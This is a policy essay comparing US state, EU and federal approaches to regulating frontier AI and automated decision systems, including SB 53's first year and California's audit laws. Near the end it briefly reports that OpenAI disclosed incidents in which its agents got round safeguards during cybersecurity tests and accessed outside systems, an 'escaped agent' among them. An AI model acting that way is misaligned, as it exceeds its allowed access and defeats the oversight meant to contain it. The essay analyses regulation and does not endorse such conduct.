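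New York kept or added a few rules stricter than California's. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California allows 15 days, and large developers must register with the state and pay for their own supervision. But the amendments also deleted the act's protections for whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects.

The amendments also changed the supervisor. The original act chose the state's homeland security and emergency division, much as SB 53 uses California's emergency office. The final act instead creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. In 2024, that department told insurers to check their AI for unfair discrimination, so it will now oversee parts of both subjects, under separate rules. The same duties fitted into two quite different agencies, which is a problem for the inheritance explanation.

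New York's main proposal on automated decisions, the New York AI Act, is a separate bill. The bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 1169--B*, would amend the state's civil rights law to make developers and deployers take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about work, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. They would have to commission regular audits, and people could appeal a decision to a human.

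The New York AI Act has done no better than California's bills. The Senate passed it in June 2025, but it died in the Assembly the following January, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*. The Senate sent the Assembly a revised version on 3 June 2026, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *NY S01169*. Legislators adjourned for the year within days.

AB 1018 probably exempted a general-purpose chatbot if its developer had never advertised it for judging people. Under the New York bill, a developer that didn't want its general-purpose model used for important decisions would have to forbid such uses in its contracts, say so in its marketing, and take reasonable steps to prevent them. The bill would therefore give some frontier developers duties concerning bias, even though it is separate from the frontier law.

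New York legislators also promoted the New York AI Act and the RAISE Act as one package, along with a bill on automated decisions by state agencies, in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package* (Gonzalez, 2025). Wiener and Bauer-Kahan don't seem to have presented their California bills this way. Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate author, joined Gonzalez at the announcement and co-sponsors the New York AI Act. This looks more like a deliberate decision to split the subjects between bills than anything in California's record. But the announcement gives no reason for using separate bills, and legislators often promote unrelated bills together.

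New York's coalitions resemble California's too closely to provide a good test of local politics. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) records that two unions supported the New York AI Act at a hearing in January, while technology and personnel groups criticised it, including TechNet, which had also opposed California's bills. Industry witnesses argued that existing discrimination law was adequate, and also that the country needed a national standard because state regulation couldn't work. Senator Michelle Hinchey replied that the two arguments couldn't both be true. The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, also argues that existing discrimination law is adequate, in its *S.1169-A (Gonzalez) / A.8884 (Solages)*.

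The Assembly did not act on the New York AI Act, but legislators remained interested in how people use AI. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes a session that moved from regulating developers to regulating particular uses. Both houses also passed a bill requiring many businesses to disclose how AI affected their hiring, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026). As in California, narrow bills on particular uses got further than the general one.

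### Colorado

Colorado did pass a general law in 2024, but replaced it before it took effect. The original act aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination by "high-risk" systems and required impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, a few weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Colorado's new law drops the old law's requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new law also regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of "artificial intelligence". California's privacy agency made a similar change of terms a year earlier.

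Colorado's narrower statute mostly imposes duties to document systems and inform people, and gives some rights to the people affected. These apply when a tool "materially influence[s]" an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). That wording seems to include tools that only advise a human, which was CalChamber's main complaint about AB 1018.

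As of the end of 2026, Colorado's new AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules on its disclosure requirements by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). A lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the law.

Colorado has no law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but this is weak evidence that its legislators consider the subjects distinct, since most American frontier developers are based in California and Colorado had less reason to regulate them. Colorado is more useful as evidence about AB 1018, because it shows that a state legislature can pass a general law on automated decisions. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports broad support from both parties. But Colorado kept its law only by dropping the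 assessments, and AB 1018 failed even after Bauer-Kahan had removed its own.

### Connecticut

Connecticut covered both subjects in one act, SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 29 May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The act also covers companion chatbots, social media, worker training and labels for AI-generated content.

The act's employment provisions mainly require notices. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants and workers when they use software that meaningfully alters decisions such as hiring or dismissal. They don't have to audit the software for bias. An employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming the software, but a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, as under California's civil rights rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* traces parts of these provisions to California's privacy rules, Colorado's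 2024 act and a New York City law.

The frontier part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) only protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents to the state. It takes its thresholds for computing power, revenue, casualties and property damage from SB 53, but its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a model evading its developer's or user's control. The maximum civil penalty is $1,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaches of SB 53's safety duties.

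Connecticut's legislators combined the subjects in one act without connecting them. The definition of catastrophic risk applies only to the whistleblower section, and the employment rules depend on how an employer uses a tool, whatever the tool's size. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), a committee's account of an earlier version, puts whistleblowers under a heading about protecting residents and employment decisions under one about fair and responsible innovation.

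According to the same report, the Senate's president and its other Democrats submitted testimony for the bill. So did unions representing service and communications workers, though the service workers' union wanted workers to have a right to sue. The state's business association liked the training programmes but called the regulations duplicative. A telecommunications group wanted the employment rules to cover only decisions made without human involvement, much as CalChamber did in California.

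Most of the business objections were about employment, and few were about frontier models. The advocacy group Connecticut Voices for Children objected that the bar for catastrophic risk was "extremely high" and asked for additional risk tiers modelled on the EU's act. Such tiers could have connected the two subjects, but the final act doesn't include them.

Connecticut's SB 5 weakens the claim that employment rules would inevitably have defeated a frontier bill. But SB 5 required so little of frontier developers that they had hardly any reason to oppose it, so it is weaker evidence about whether a bill with SB 53's duties could have passed with employment rules attached. Lamont had also threatened to veto a more ambitious AI bill in 2025, which then failed. A combined bill may be easier to pass when each part is weak and the bill includes provisions its critics want.

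Connecticut's constitution has no general rule limiting a bill to one subject, which makes a package like SB 5 easier to assemble. But California's single-subject rule probably wouldn't have prevented a similar package.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a much stronger example of a combined law because it imposes substantial duties for both automated decisions and frontier AI. One chapter covers high-risk uses, including software for hiring and firing, credit scoring, and decisions about public benefits. Another covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

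The EU's definition of systemic risk covers some of the same subjects as California's measures on automated decisions and privacy. It includes harm to public health, safety, public security, society as a whole and fundamental rights, which in EU law include non-discrimination and the protection of personal data. If a frontier model discriminated against job applicants across Europe, its developer might therefore have to treat that as a systemic risk.

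The EU's definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Designing a biological weapon may require such capabilities, but discrimination doesn't. This difference is the best argument for treating the subjects differently, and the EU wrote it into the law. Neither of California's frontier bills contains a similar limit.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. The final code names four risks that developers must always assess:

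- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers who sign it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely match the kinds of act that SB 53 lists. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to non-discrimination and privacy. But if a developer concludes that its model's biases aren't a systemic risk, the code doesn't require it to analyse them further, whereas it can't rule out biological weapons in this way.

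In practice, the code moves the EU much closer to California's division, though it doesn't remove fundamental rights from the act. The Commission, the EU's executive, could still disagree with a developer's conclusion. Unlike California's frontier bills, the code started with discrimination on its main list, and its drafters then demoted it. They may have done so because of industry pressure, or because discrimination fits badly with the act's requirement about high-impact capabilities.

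The AI Act connects its rules for models with its rules for uses in a way that SB 53 doesn't. The developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build products on it technical information that helps them meet their own duties. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool can take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to rank CVs could therefore face more responsibility in Europe than under the last version of AB 1018.

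The European Union has a single AI statute but divides enforcement between the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most high-risk uses. An older data protection law separately limits decisions made entirely by software.

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The rules for most high-risk uses were due a year later, but the Commission proposed postponing them, and Goodwin mentions a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the act's implementation. Europe has therefore also started regulating general-purpose models before many everyday uses, although it wrote the rules on uses first.

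The order in which the EU's rules were written helps explain why Europe has one act. The Commission proposed it in 2021 to regulate particular uses, and lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. California also had a pending bill on automated decisions in 2023, AB 331, but Wiener wrote a separate frontier bill. Any California legislator can do that. In the EU, normally only the Commission can propose a law, so lawmakers who wanted rules on large models had a strong reason to amend the existing bill. California's separate laws may owe something to this procedural difference, which is distinct from any judgment about the harms or bargain between interest groups.

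### The federal government

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered both frontier models and automated decisions. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 1047 used four months later. It also told federal agencies to address AI discrimination in hiring, housing and public benefits. The order is weaker evidence than a statute that the two subjects can be governed together, because a president can instruct many agencies in one document without creating a single regulator. But anyone who borrowed its threshold had an example of how to cover both.

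President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His allies in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI models or automated decision systems, which would have blocked both kinds of law. Republican senators joined Democrats to stop it, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

In December 2025 Trump issued another executive order, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes as aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. The order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous, including any that make models alter "truthful outputs" or that may violate free speech by compelling disclosures.

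The first category mainly threatens discrimination laws. The order named Colorado's and argued that banning algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. The second category may threaten SB 53's disclosure duties. A draft leaked that November had criticised the law as based on speculative fears of catastrophe, but the final order omitted that passage. The administration therefore objected to each kind of law for a different reason, and was more openly hostile to the discrimination laws.

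The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but it called for federal legislation to override state laws that conflicted with national policy, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety and the states' own use of AI. Frontier safety and discrimination were not among the exceptions.

By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to act, but Cooley advised companies that the California and New York frontier laws would remain in force until Congress or a court intervened. In September, executives of leading AI companies met Trump to endorse an approach based on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

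Members of Congress who want more regulation have also tended to write separate bills for the two subjects. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal programme to evaluate the risks of advanced AI, while Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act concerns discrimination. The proposed moratorium on state laws treated the subjects together. Legislators must decide what each company should do when they create duties, but not when they block state laws.

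### Why these are not independent cases

The frontier laws in California, New York and Connecticut share text and origins, so their agreement on what counts as a catastrophe is poor evidence that three legislatures independently reached the same view. The Future of Privacy Forum traces both SB 53 and the original RAISE Act to SB 1047. New York's amendments then copied much of SB 53, and Connecticut copied SB 53's definitions. If Wiener had included discrimination in SB 1047, the other states might have copied that too.

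The state laws on automated decisions also borrow from one another. Colorado's 2024 act closely followed a Connecticut bill from the same year, and Connecticut's 2026 act borrowed from Colorado in turn. Federal pressure affects all the states at once. In SB 5, Connecticut's legislators avoided the term "algorithmic discrimination," which Holland & Knight note had drawn scrutiny elsewhere.

Copying still involves some choice. Hochul could have insisted on California's disclosure rules and also asked for the protections against bias that a New York bill contained. But states have a practical reason to copy a frontier law unchanged, because developers can then use much of the same paperwork in each state. That reason would apply even if the original law's scope were poorly chosen.

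Europe's approach is more independent of California's, because the Commission proposed its act almost three years before Wiener introduced SB 1047. But Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who publicly supported SB 1047, chaired one of the groups that drafted the systemic-risk part of the EU's code. The resemblance between the code's list and SB 53's may partly reflect the concerns of a small community of experts.

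South Korea also combines these subjects in one law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act covers "high-impact" uses such as hiring and loan decisions and sets safety duties for systems trained with very large computing power. Its drafters knew the European act well, so it too is only a partly independent example.

Showing that the subjects naturally lead to separate laws would require several governments to have arrived at such laws independently, and New York did not arrive at its own that way. One example is enough to show that a single act can cover both subjects, and the EU provides it.

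## Arguments for and against separate laws, and the first year of practice

California could have put both subjects in one law, as the EU's act shows. A fair test of whether it should have is whether people would be better protected if the two sets of rules were joined, or at least better coordinated. The history of the bills can't settle the question, because an unplanned arrangement can still work well.

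### Who controls the danger

One argument for a separate frontier law is that only developers can take the most important precautions. Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the most advanced models should be regulated before release because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, and models can spread quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion in a June 2026 essay, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

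Deployers have more control than developers over decisions about people. A landlord chooses which records to feed into a screening tool, what score is too low, and whether anyone reads the applications. The developer of a general-purpose model can't test it for every such choice.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) disputes the claim about developers. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from password theft, so Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences belong downstream, for example in email scanners.

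California's 2026 laws partly support them. According to the Governor of California, one requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they ship, so firms that train no AI models now have to take precautions against biological attack. SB 503 departs from the usual pattern in the opposite direction, since it makes developers of clinical decision tools look for and reduce foreseeable bias, whatever the hospital does (as Tobey and colleagues explain).

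Developers and deployers therefore both have some control over each kind of harm, but to different degrees. That is a good reason to give them different duties, but the EU does so within one act.

### Whether the subjects need different experts

SB 813, as then drafted, would have created a seven-member commission to set standards for auditing AI. CalChamber argued in its letter on the bill that health care, finance, cybersecurity and other fields each needed specialists, and that no seven people could know enough about all of them.

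This is plausible, because someone who can judge whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen probably can't judge whether a lender's model treats borrowers fairly. Of the two, only lending leaves a long record of decisions to check.

But this argument would justify far more than two sets of laws. Pathogens and computer intrusion also need different experts, yet SB 53 covers both, and AB 1018 would have covered both mortgages and medicine. Legislators can provide for different kinds of expertise by giving an agency specialised staff or dividing one act among several agencies.

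### Narrow laws in the Legislature and in court

Anthropic warned in 2024 that provisions outside SB 1047's "safety core" could antagonise stakeholders. This political argument has held up fairly well. Adding AB 1018's duties to SB 53 would probably have led many of the banks and hospitals that opposed AB 1018 to oppose SB 53 too.

The claim that narrow laws are also safer in court is weaker. Courts can usually strike down one part of a statute and keep the rest, if the rest makes sense without it. Federal preemption can likewise override part of a statute and leave the rest in force. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes a bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would override new state duties on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports. If it passed, it would threaten those duties whether California had put them in a separate law or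 a combined one, and mostly leave rules on hiring software alone.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let large developers comply with a similar or stricter federal standard instead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). This option suits a narrow law because a federal equivalent is easier to find for rules on one subject, though a chapter of a broader act could include it too.

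### How much existing law covers

The Business Council of New York State argues that existing discrimination law is adequate for automated decisions. If that were also true in California, the state would need a new law only for catastrophes.

For jobs, the argument has some force, because a rejected applicant can already sue over software that discriminates unintentionally. The civil rights statute that allows such suits also prohibits landlords' practices that have an unjustified discriminatory effect. Protection is less consistent outside jobs and housing. The Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers businesses in general, normally requires intentional discrimination, as the state Supreme Court held in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991). If a car-loan model unintentionally gives one ethnic group lower scores, a borrower from that group may have to rely on federal credit law. In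 April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended discrimination.

Discrimination law also depends on people suspecting that something went wrong, and a borrower who doesn't know that software made the decision has little reason to look for a pattern in it. A tool that misreads someone's income may not break any discrimination law. AB 1018's notices and appeals would have helped in both situations, so existing law doesn't cover everything the bill would have.

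### When one model causes both kinds of harm

Bommasani, Hudson, Adeli and colleagues (2021) warned in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that products built on a model inherit its defects. Suppose a frontier model rates CVs slightly lower when they have a woman's name. Thousands of employers might use products with that bias, and each would see only a few cases. The developer is in the best position to find the bias, but SB 53 doesn't require it to look for the bias or warn customers.

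This is a strong argument for asking frontier developers to address bias, but a weaker one for a single statute, because a separate law could impose that duty. A developer also can't easily anticipate how each employer will instruct the model, so employers would still need to run their own tests.

TechNet, which represents technology companies, raised a different problem in its letter opposing SB 813. It feared "two parallel and potentially inconsistent compliance regimes for the same underlying technology", because legislators were negotiating audits of companion chatbots in other bills. A company could pay twice for similar work. The final version of SB 813 addresses this by directing the state to accept, where practicable, existing audits that meet its requirements.

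### Harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until it can't withstand a further shock. If Kasirzadeh is right, laws that cover only single disasters could leave out the accumulative kind.

A slow weakening of institutions would be hard to report within 15 days, and there might be no single developer to hold responsible. But the drafters of SB 53 could have gone further by keeping the July 2025 wording, which counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct".

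Restoring those words wouldn't make SB 53 cover biased hiring, though, because the law's other limits would still exclude it. For the law to count accumulated unfairness, legislators would have to change both what it treats as harm and how it adds harms together.

### The gap that AB 1018 left

Samantha Gordon of TechEquity saw "gaping holes" after AB 2930 failed in 2024, and they remained two years later, when AB 1018 also failed. Separating the subjects let the state finish its work on frontier AI while leaving its work on automated decisions and privacy incomplete.

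That counts against separation only if a combined bill would have done better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frontier bill alone had an 80% chance of becoming law and a bill on automated decisions had a 30% chance. Together, the separate bills would put an average of 1.1 subjects into law. A combined bill would put in both subjects or neither, so it would need at least a 55% chance of becoming law to match that average. If rules on automated decisions matter twice as much as frontier rules, it would need only about a 47% chance.

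No one knows whether a combined bill would have passed. Newsom's interest in a frontier law might have helped pass the rules on automated decisions, but opposition to those rules might have defeated the frontier law too. Connecticut passed a combined law by requiring very little of frontier developers. Given how many organisations opposed AB 1018, a California bill with strong duties on both subjects seems unlikely to pass.

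### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Responding to a 2023 open letter that called for an AI pause, Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and colleagues (2023) argued that talk of a hypothetical apocalypse distracts from harm that AI companies are already doing. If they are right, a separate law on catastrophe could make things worse by letting politicians claim that they have dealt with AI.

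Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't reduce their worry about immediate harms such as bias.

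Legislators' time is more limited than the public's concern, so the experiments don't settle whether work on frontier AI crowds out other AI laws. But California's record doesn't show much crowding out either. In the year after Newsom signed SB 53, he signed laws on firing by software, emotion-reading tools at work, biased clinical tools and children's chatbots. Opposition and estimated costs explain AB 1018's failure better than a lack of attention does.

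Enforcing the frontier AI law could still crowd out enforcement of the rules on automated decisions and privacy. The attorney general enforces SB 53 and shares responsibility for SB 947 and the privacy rules, and lawyers working on a large case against an AI company can't investigate employers at the same time. Most of the rules on automated decisions haven't taken effect yet, so this will be easier to judge after 2027.

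### SB 53's first year: frameworks and alleged violations

SB 53's safety duties began on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published its compliance framework the month before. The framework closely follows the law's list of risks, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

According to the California State Assembly analysis, the law doesn't prescribe particular standards for what developers disclose in these frameworks and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes.

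The first public accusations were that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI denied this, and the two sides disagreed about when the framework's wording required those safeguards. In September the group made a new allegation about OpenAI's Astra models, saying that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

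These are an advocacy group's allegations, and no court has ruled on them, but they show that outsiders can use a published framework to check a company's conduct. One weakness is that critics have less to check if a company promises less. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

### SB 53's first year: incidents and enforcement

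The public can't tell how many incidents developers reported in 2026. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised annual summaries only in 2027, according to another law firm, McGuireWoods (2025). Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of internal risks, every three months according to the National Law Review.

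MLex reports that OpenAI itself disclosed incidents in which its agents got round safeguards during cybersecurity tests and accessed outside computer systems, which the company called a "warning shot". The state believed that SB 53 didn't require a report of the Hugging Face hack, apparently because nobody was hurt. So in its first year the law's reporting rule missed the kind of event many people would expect a frontier safety law to cover.

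Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless announced a formal investigation of the hack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In *Rob Bonta*, Cheng (2026) quotes him as saying that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

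In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations of deceptive safety claims and public nuisance.

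Neither accusation depends on SB 53. California's nuisance law dates from the 1870s, and local governments have used it against makers of lead paint. The nuisance law has no threshold of 50 deaths, and a court can order a defendant to remove the danger as well as pay for it. SB 53 prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, so some of the same facts might also support a claim under SB 53.

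The case complicates the argument that old laws are enough for everyday harms while frontier AI needs a new one, because in the first big test the state used old, general law to deal with a frontier developer. It also shows that SB 53's high thresholds leave gaps in its coverage of frontier AI, since small harms can fall outside the law even when an escaped agent causes them.

### What was in force on automated decisions

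California has much less experience with its laws on automated decisions and privacy. Throughout 2026, employers had to follow the civil rights rules on automated decisions, and businesses covered by the privacy statute had to assess the risks of using ADMT for important decisions. But the privacy rules' requirements for notices, explanations and opt-outs do not begin until 1 January 2027, and employers do not have to comply with SB 947 until six months after that. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, already counts SB 947 among the year's victories for the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

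It would therefore be unfair to conclude from 2026 that the frontier law works better. The law produced more documents and headlines, but rejected applicants still had no right to a notice or an explanation that year, so the year's results can't show whether such rights help.

### SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside audits of AI, McNerney's SB 813 and Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405. McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had announced the bills as a pair. Wiener and Bauer-Kahan don't seem to have done the same with their bills on frontier AI and automated decisions.

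Earlier attempts to require audits had failed for both subjects. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that drafts of SB 53, AB 1018, SB 503 and several chatbot bills had included audit requirements, but none of these requirements had become law. It quoted a letter in which CalChamber and other business groups called the current system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could do audits and how.

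AB 1405 sets rules for the auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must be independent of the company they audit and can't review their own work, though licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead. Auditors must give the company a report that describes any deficiencies and anything they couldn't examine. The law doesn't require the company to publish the report.

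SB 813 creates a more select group of auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can earn this title by showing expertise in assessing AI risks. A company may pay one of these organisations to assess it, but the fee can't depend on the result.

Neither law requires an audit. SB 813 gives companies a reason to get one voluntarily, because when someone claims that an AI system harmed them, a court may consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law, though the audit isn't conclusive. An earlier version of the bill would have created a presumption that a developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care.

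Illinois chose differently in July 2026, when it became the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex. OpenAI and Anthropic supported that law and both California ones. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that BSA, a software trade group, opposed the California bills because it thought a separate state regime would make regulation more fragmented while national and international standards were still developing.

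### Whether auditors may assess bias and privacy

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law", without specifying which state law. Their definitions of AI are broad enough to include a small tenant-screening program as well as a frontier model. AB 1405 also has auditors list the California laws under which they work, so the register could include one firm that checks SB 53 frameworks and another that checks SB 947 procedures.

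| Law | When its duties apply | Could a covered AI audit check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes, including whether a developer follows its framework |
| Privacy agency's rules | Risk assessments since January 2026; notices and explanations from January 2027 | Yes |
| Civil rights rules on employment | Since October 2025 | Arguably, since they ban discrimination but don't require particular controls |
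| SB 947 | From July 2027 | Yes, including how managers corroborate a system's output |
| SB 503 | Signed in September 2026 | Yes, including efforts to find and reduce clinical bias |
| SB 1119, on companion chatbots | Signed in September 2026 | Yes, and it makes child safety audits compulsory |

It is less clear whether AB 1405 covers audits under the civil rights rules, which encourage employers to test hiring software for bias but don't require them to. On a strict reading, the testing isn't "necessary" for compliance, so the law wouldn't cover an audit of it, and an unregistered auditor could do the work without meeting AB 1405's standards. On a broader reading, an employer needs some kind of control to avoid discriminating, so the law would cover the audit.

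SB 813's verification organisations have a wider scope. The law defines their expertise as assessing "the risks posed by an AI system or model", without limiting the kind of risk, and allows them to register without checking legal compliance. They could therefore offer to test a lender's model for bias even where no state law required any controls.

SB 813 was narrower at first. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a 2025 version had applicants explain how they would deal with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models acting autonomously or escaping. The final law has no such list. Few Californian AI bills have started with frontier dangers and ended up open to other subjects, as this one did. The bill also lost its presumption in favour of certified developers and its proposed commission.

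Some traces of its origin remain. The agency must include AI safety experts in the working groups that help it identify standards, but it only has to consult consumer and labour groups as appropriate. A release from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, quotes him on threats to humanity and doesn't mention discrimination or privacy. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported the bill, did want auditors to verify privacy and accuracy, among other outcomes.

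The audit laws could give California one profession that works on both subjects under common rules on independence and competence, but they don't create a common set of duties. An auditor whom OpenAI hires to check its SB 53 framework has no obligation to look for bias, and the employer whose model wrongly rejected 300,000 applicants could still decline to hire an auditor. The state has no rule for many credit decisions, so an auditor reviewing the software that makes them has no legal requirement to check it against.

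Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a "first step" towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. If legislators require more audits, they could have the same auditors handle a frontier model's safety tests and a lender's bias tests while keeping the laws separate.
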